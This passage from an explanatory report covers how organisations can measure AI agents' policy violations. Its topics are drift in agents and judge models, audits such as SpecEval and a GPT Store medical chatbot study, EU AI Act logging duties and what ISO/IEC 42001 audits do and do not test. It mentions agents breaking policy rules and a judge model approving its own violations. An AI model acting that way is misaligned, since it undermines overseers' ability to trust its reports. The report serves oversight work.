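- **The policy.** If the managers raise the limit to $150 and nobody tells the developers, the control will wrongly block every unapproved refund between $100 and $150.

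The retailer should therefore run its test cases on a schedule as well as after known changes, since a supplier may update a model or tool without much notice. Regular sampling can catch drift that the test cases don't anticipate, but drift is hard to recognise in small samples. If the reviewers find four violations in 2,000 interactions one month and eight in 2,000 the next, the increase could be due to chance. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, 12 violations would split at least this unevenly between the two months about 39% of the time.

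A judge model can drift too, which changes the measured rate even though behaviour hasn't changed. When Pinterest's system reports an unusual change, staff relabel the same items and send experts the ones that most affect the result. If the judge caused the change, they measure its error rates again and correct the figures for the affected days. The retailer can detect drift in its own judge by keeping a few hundred old conversations with agreed labels and checking whether an updated judge gives different verdicts on them.

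### Published comparisons of policy and behaviour

Few outsiders have compared a stated policy with what AI systems do in real use. One of the largest recent attempts, *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), collected data in January 2026 on 6,233 custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store and scored 1,500 of them against a version of OpenAI's usage policies. The share above the risk threshold was 54.3% among the 1,000 most used chatbots, 48.0% in a middle group and 33.6% among the least used.

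These figures are weak evidence of how many chatbots broke the rules. An automated system scored the chatbots' names, descriptions and suggested opening questions, not what they said to patients. The researchers also set the high-risk threshold by sorting the scores into clusters, which would produce a high-risk group even if every chatbot complied. Their privacy finding is firmer because anyone can check whether a chatbot has an accessible privacy policy. Of 170 chatbots that could send data to outside services, 57% had none.

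*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against the companies' published descriptions of how their models should behave. One model wrote test prompts for each statement in a description, the audited model answered them, and a judge model assessed whether the answers complied. The audit focused on cases where the judge and the audited model came from the same company. If the judge rejects an answer in such a case, the behaviour, the judge or the wording of the statement must be at fault. However, a model that misinterprets a statement may violate it and then approve the result. Because the prompts were artificial, the audit also can't show how often violations occur among real users.

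Companies could use their own traffic to measure how often AI agents break policy, but they rarely publish the results. Pinterest, for example, keeps its absolute violation rates for sensitive policies confidential, and its figures concern content on its site, not the behaviour of AI agents. No public study seems to have randomly sampled a company's real agent activity, both flagged and unflagged, and reported how much of it broke the company's policy.

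Developers can buy tools to measure behaviour. Alongside its policy engine, AWS announced a separate service for continuously evaluating agents, with 13 ready-made measures of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The retailer would still have to build its own measure for rule 4.

### Records that the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring and in certain regulated products. The retailer's customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk, but a program that ranks the company's job applicants would be.

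| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mainly the provider, which develops the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents |

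The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

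*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

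The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. Employers must also inform workers before using the system in the workplace.

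None of the three articles requires a company to estimate how often its system breaks the company's own policy. A log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack the rule versions and final effects that such an estimate needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share the work, records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to meet even the Act's requirements, because many failures come from unclear responsibilities or poor oversight. For example, a log entry that reads "approved by manager" looks the same whether the manager studied the case or approved fifty in a row without reading them. This argument is the researchers' interpretation of the Act, not a court ruling.

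Keeping logs doesn't help if nobody can find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. The retailer could test this by asking for the complete record of one randomly chosen decision from five months ago.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit tests

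Some companies cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that they control their AI. It is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the certification audit from the perspective of Schellman, a firm that conducts these audits. In the first stage, which takes a day or two, auditors mainly examine policies and other documents. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, they interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. The certificate lasts three years. Shorter audits in the second and third years each cover only a sample of the standard's 38 controls.

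The standard does require organisations to monitor their AI systems' performance, carry out internal audits and have management review the results, according to DQS, another certification body. An auditor would therefore want evidence that the retailer has a procedure for reviewing its agent's refunds and follows it, but would not normally take a random sample of a million conversations to find out how many broke rule 4.

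A certificate is thus evidence about the organisation, not about any particular AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate doesn't attest that a system is safe, lawful or fair, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) distinguishes the audit from an evaluation of the AI itself. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy such a framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. In 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that issue the certificates. It should make audits more consistent, but they still won't test how AI systems behave.

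Certification also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows certain European standards, which were still in preparation in 2026, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them. A business that buys an AI service from a certified supplier should therefore also ask for the supplier's own measurements, including how many unflagged interactions its reviewers read and how many violations they found.
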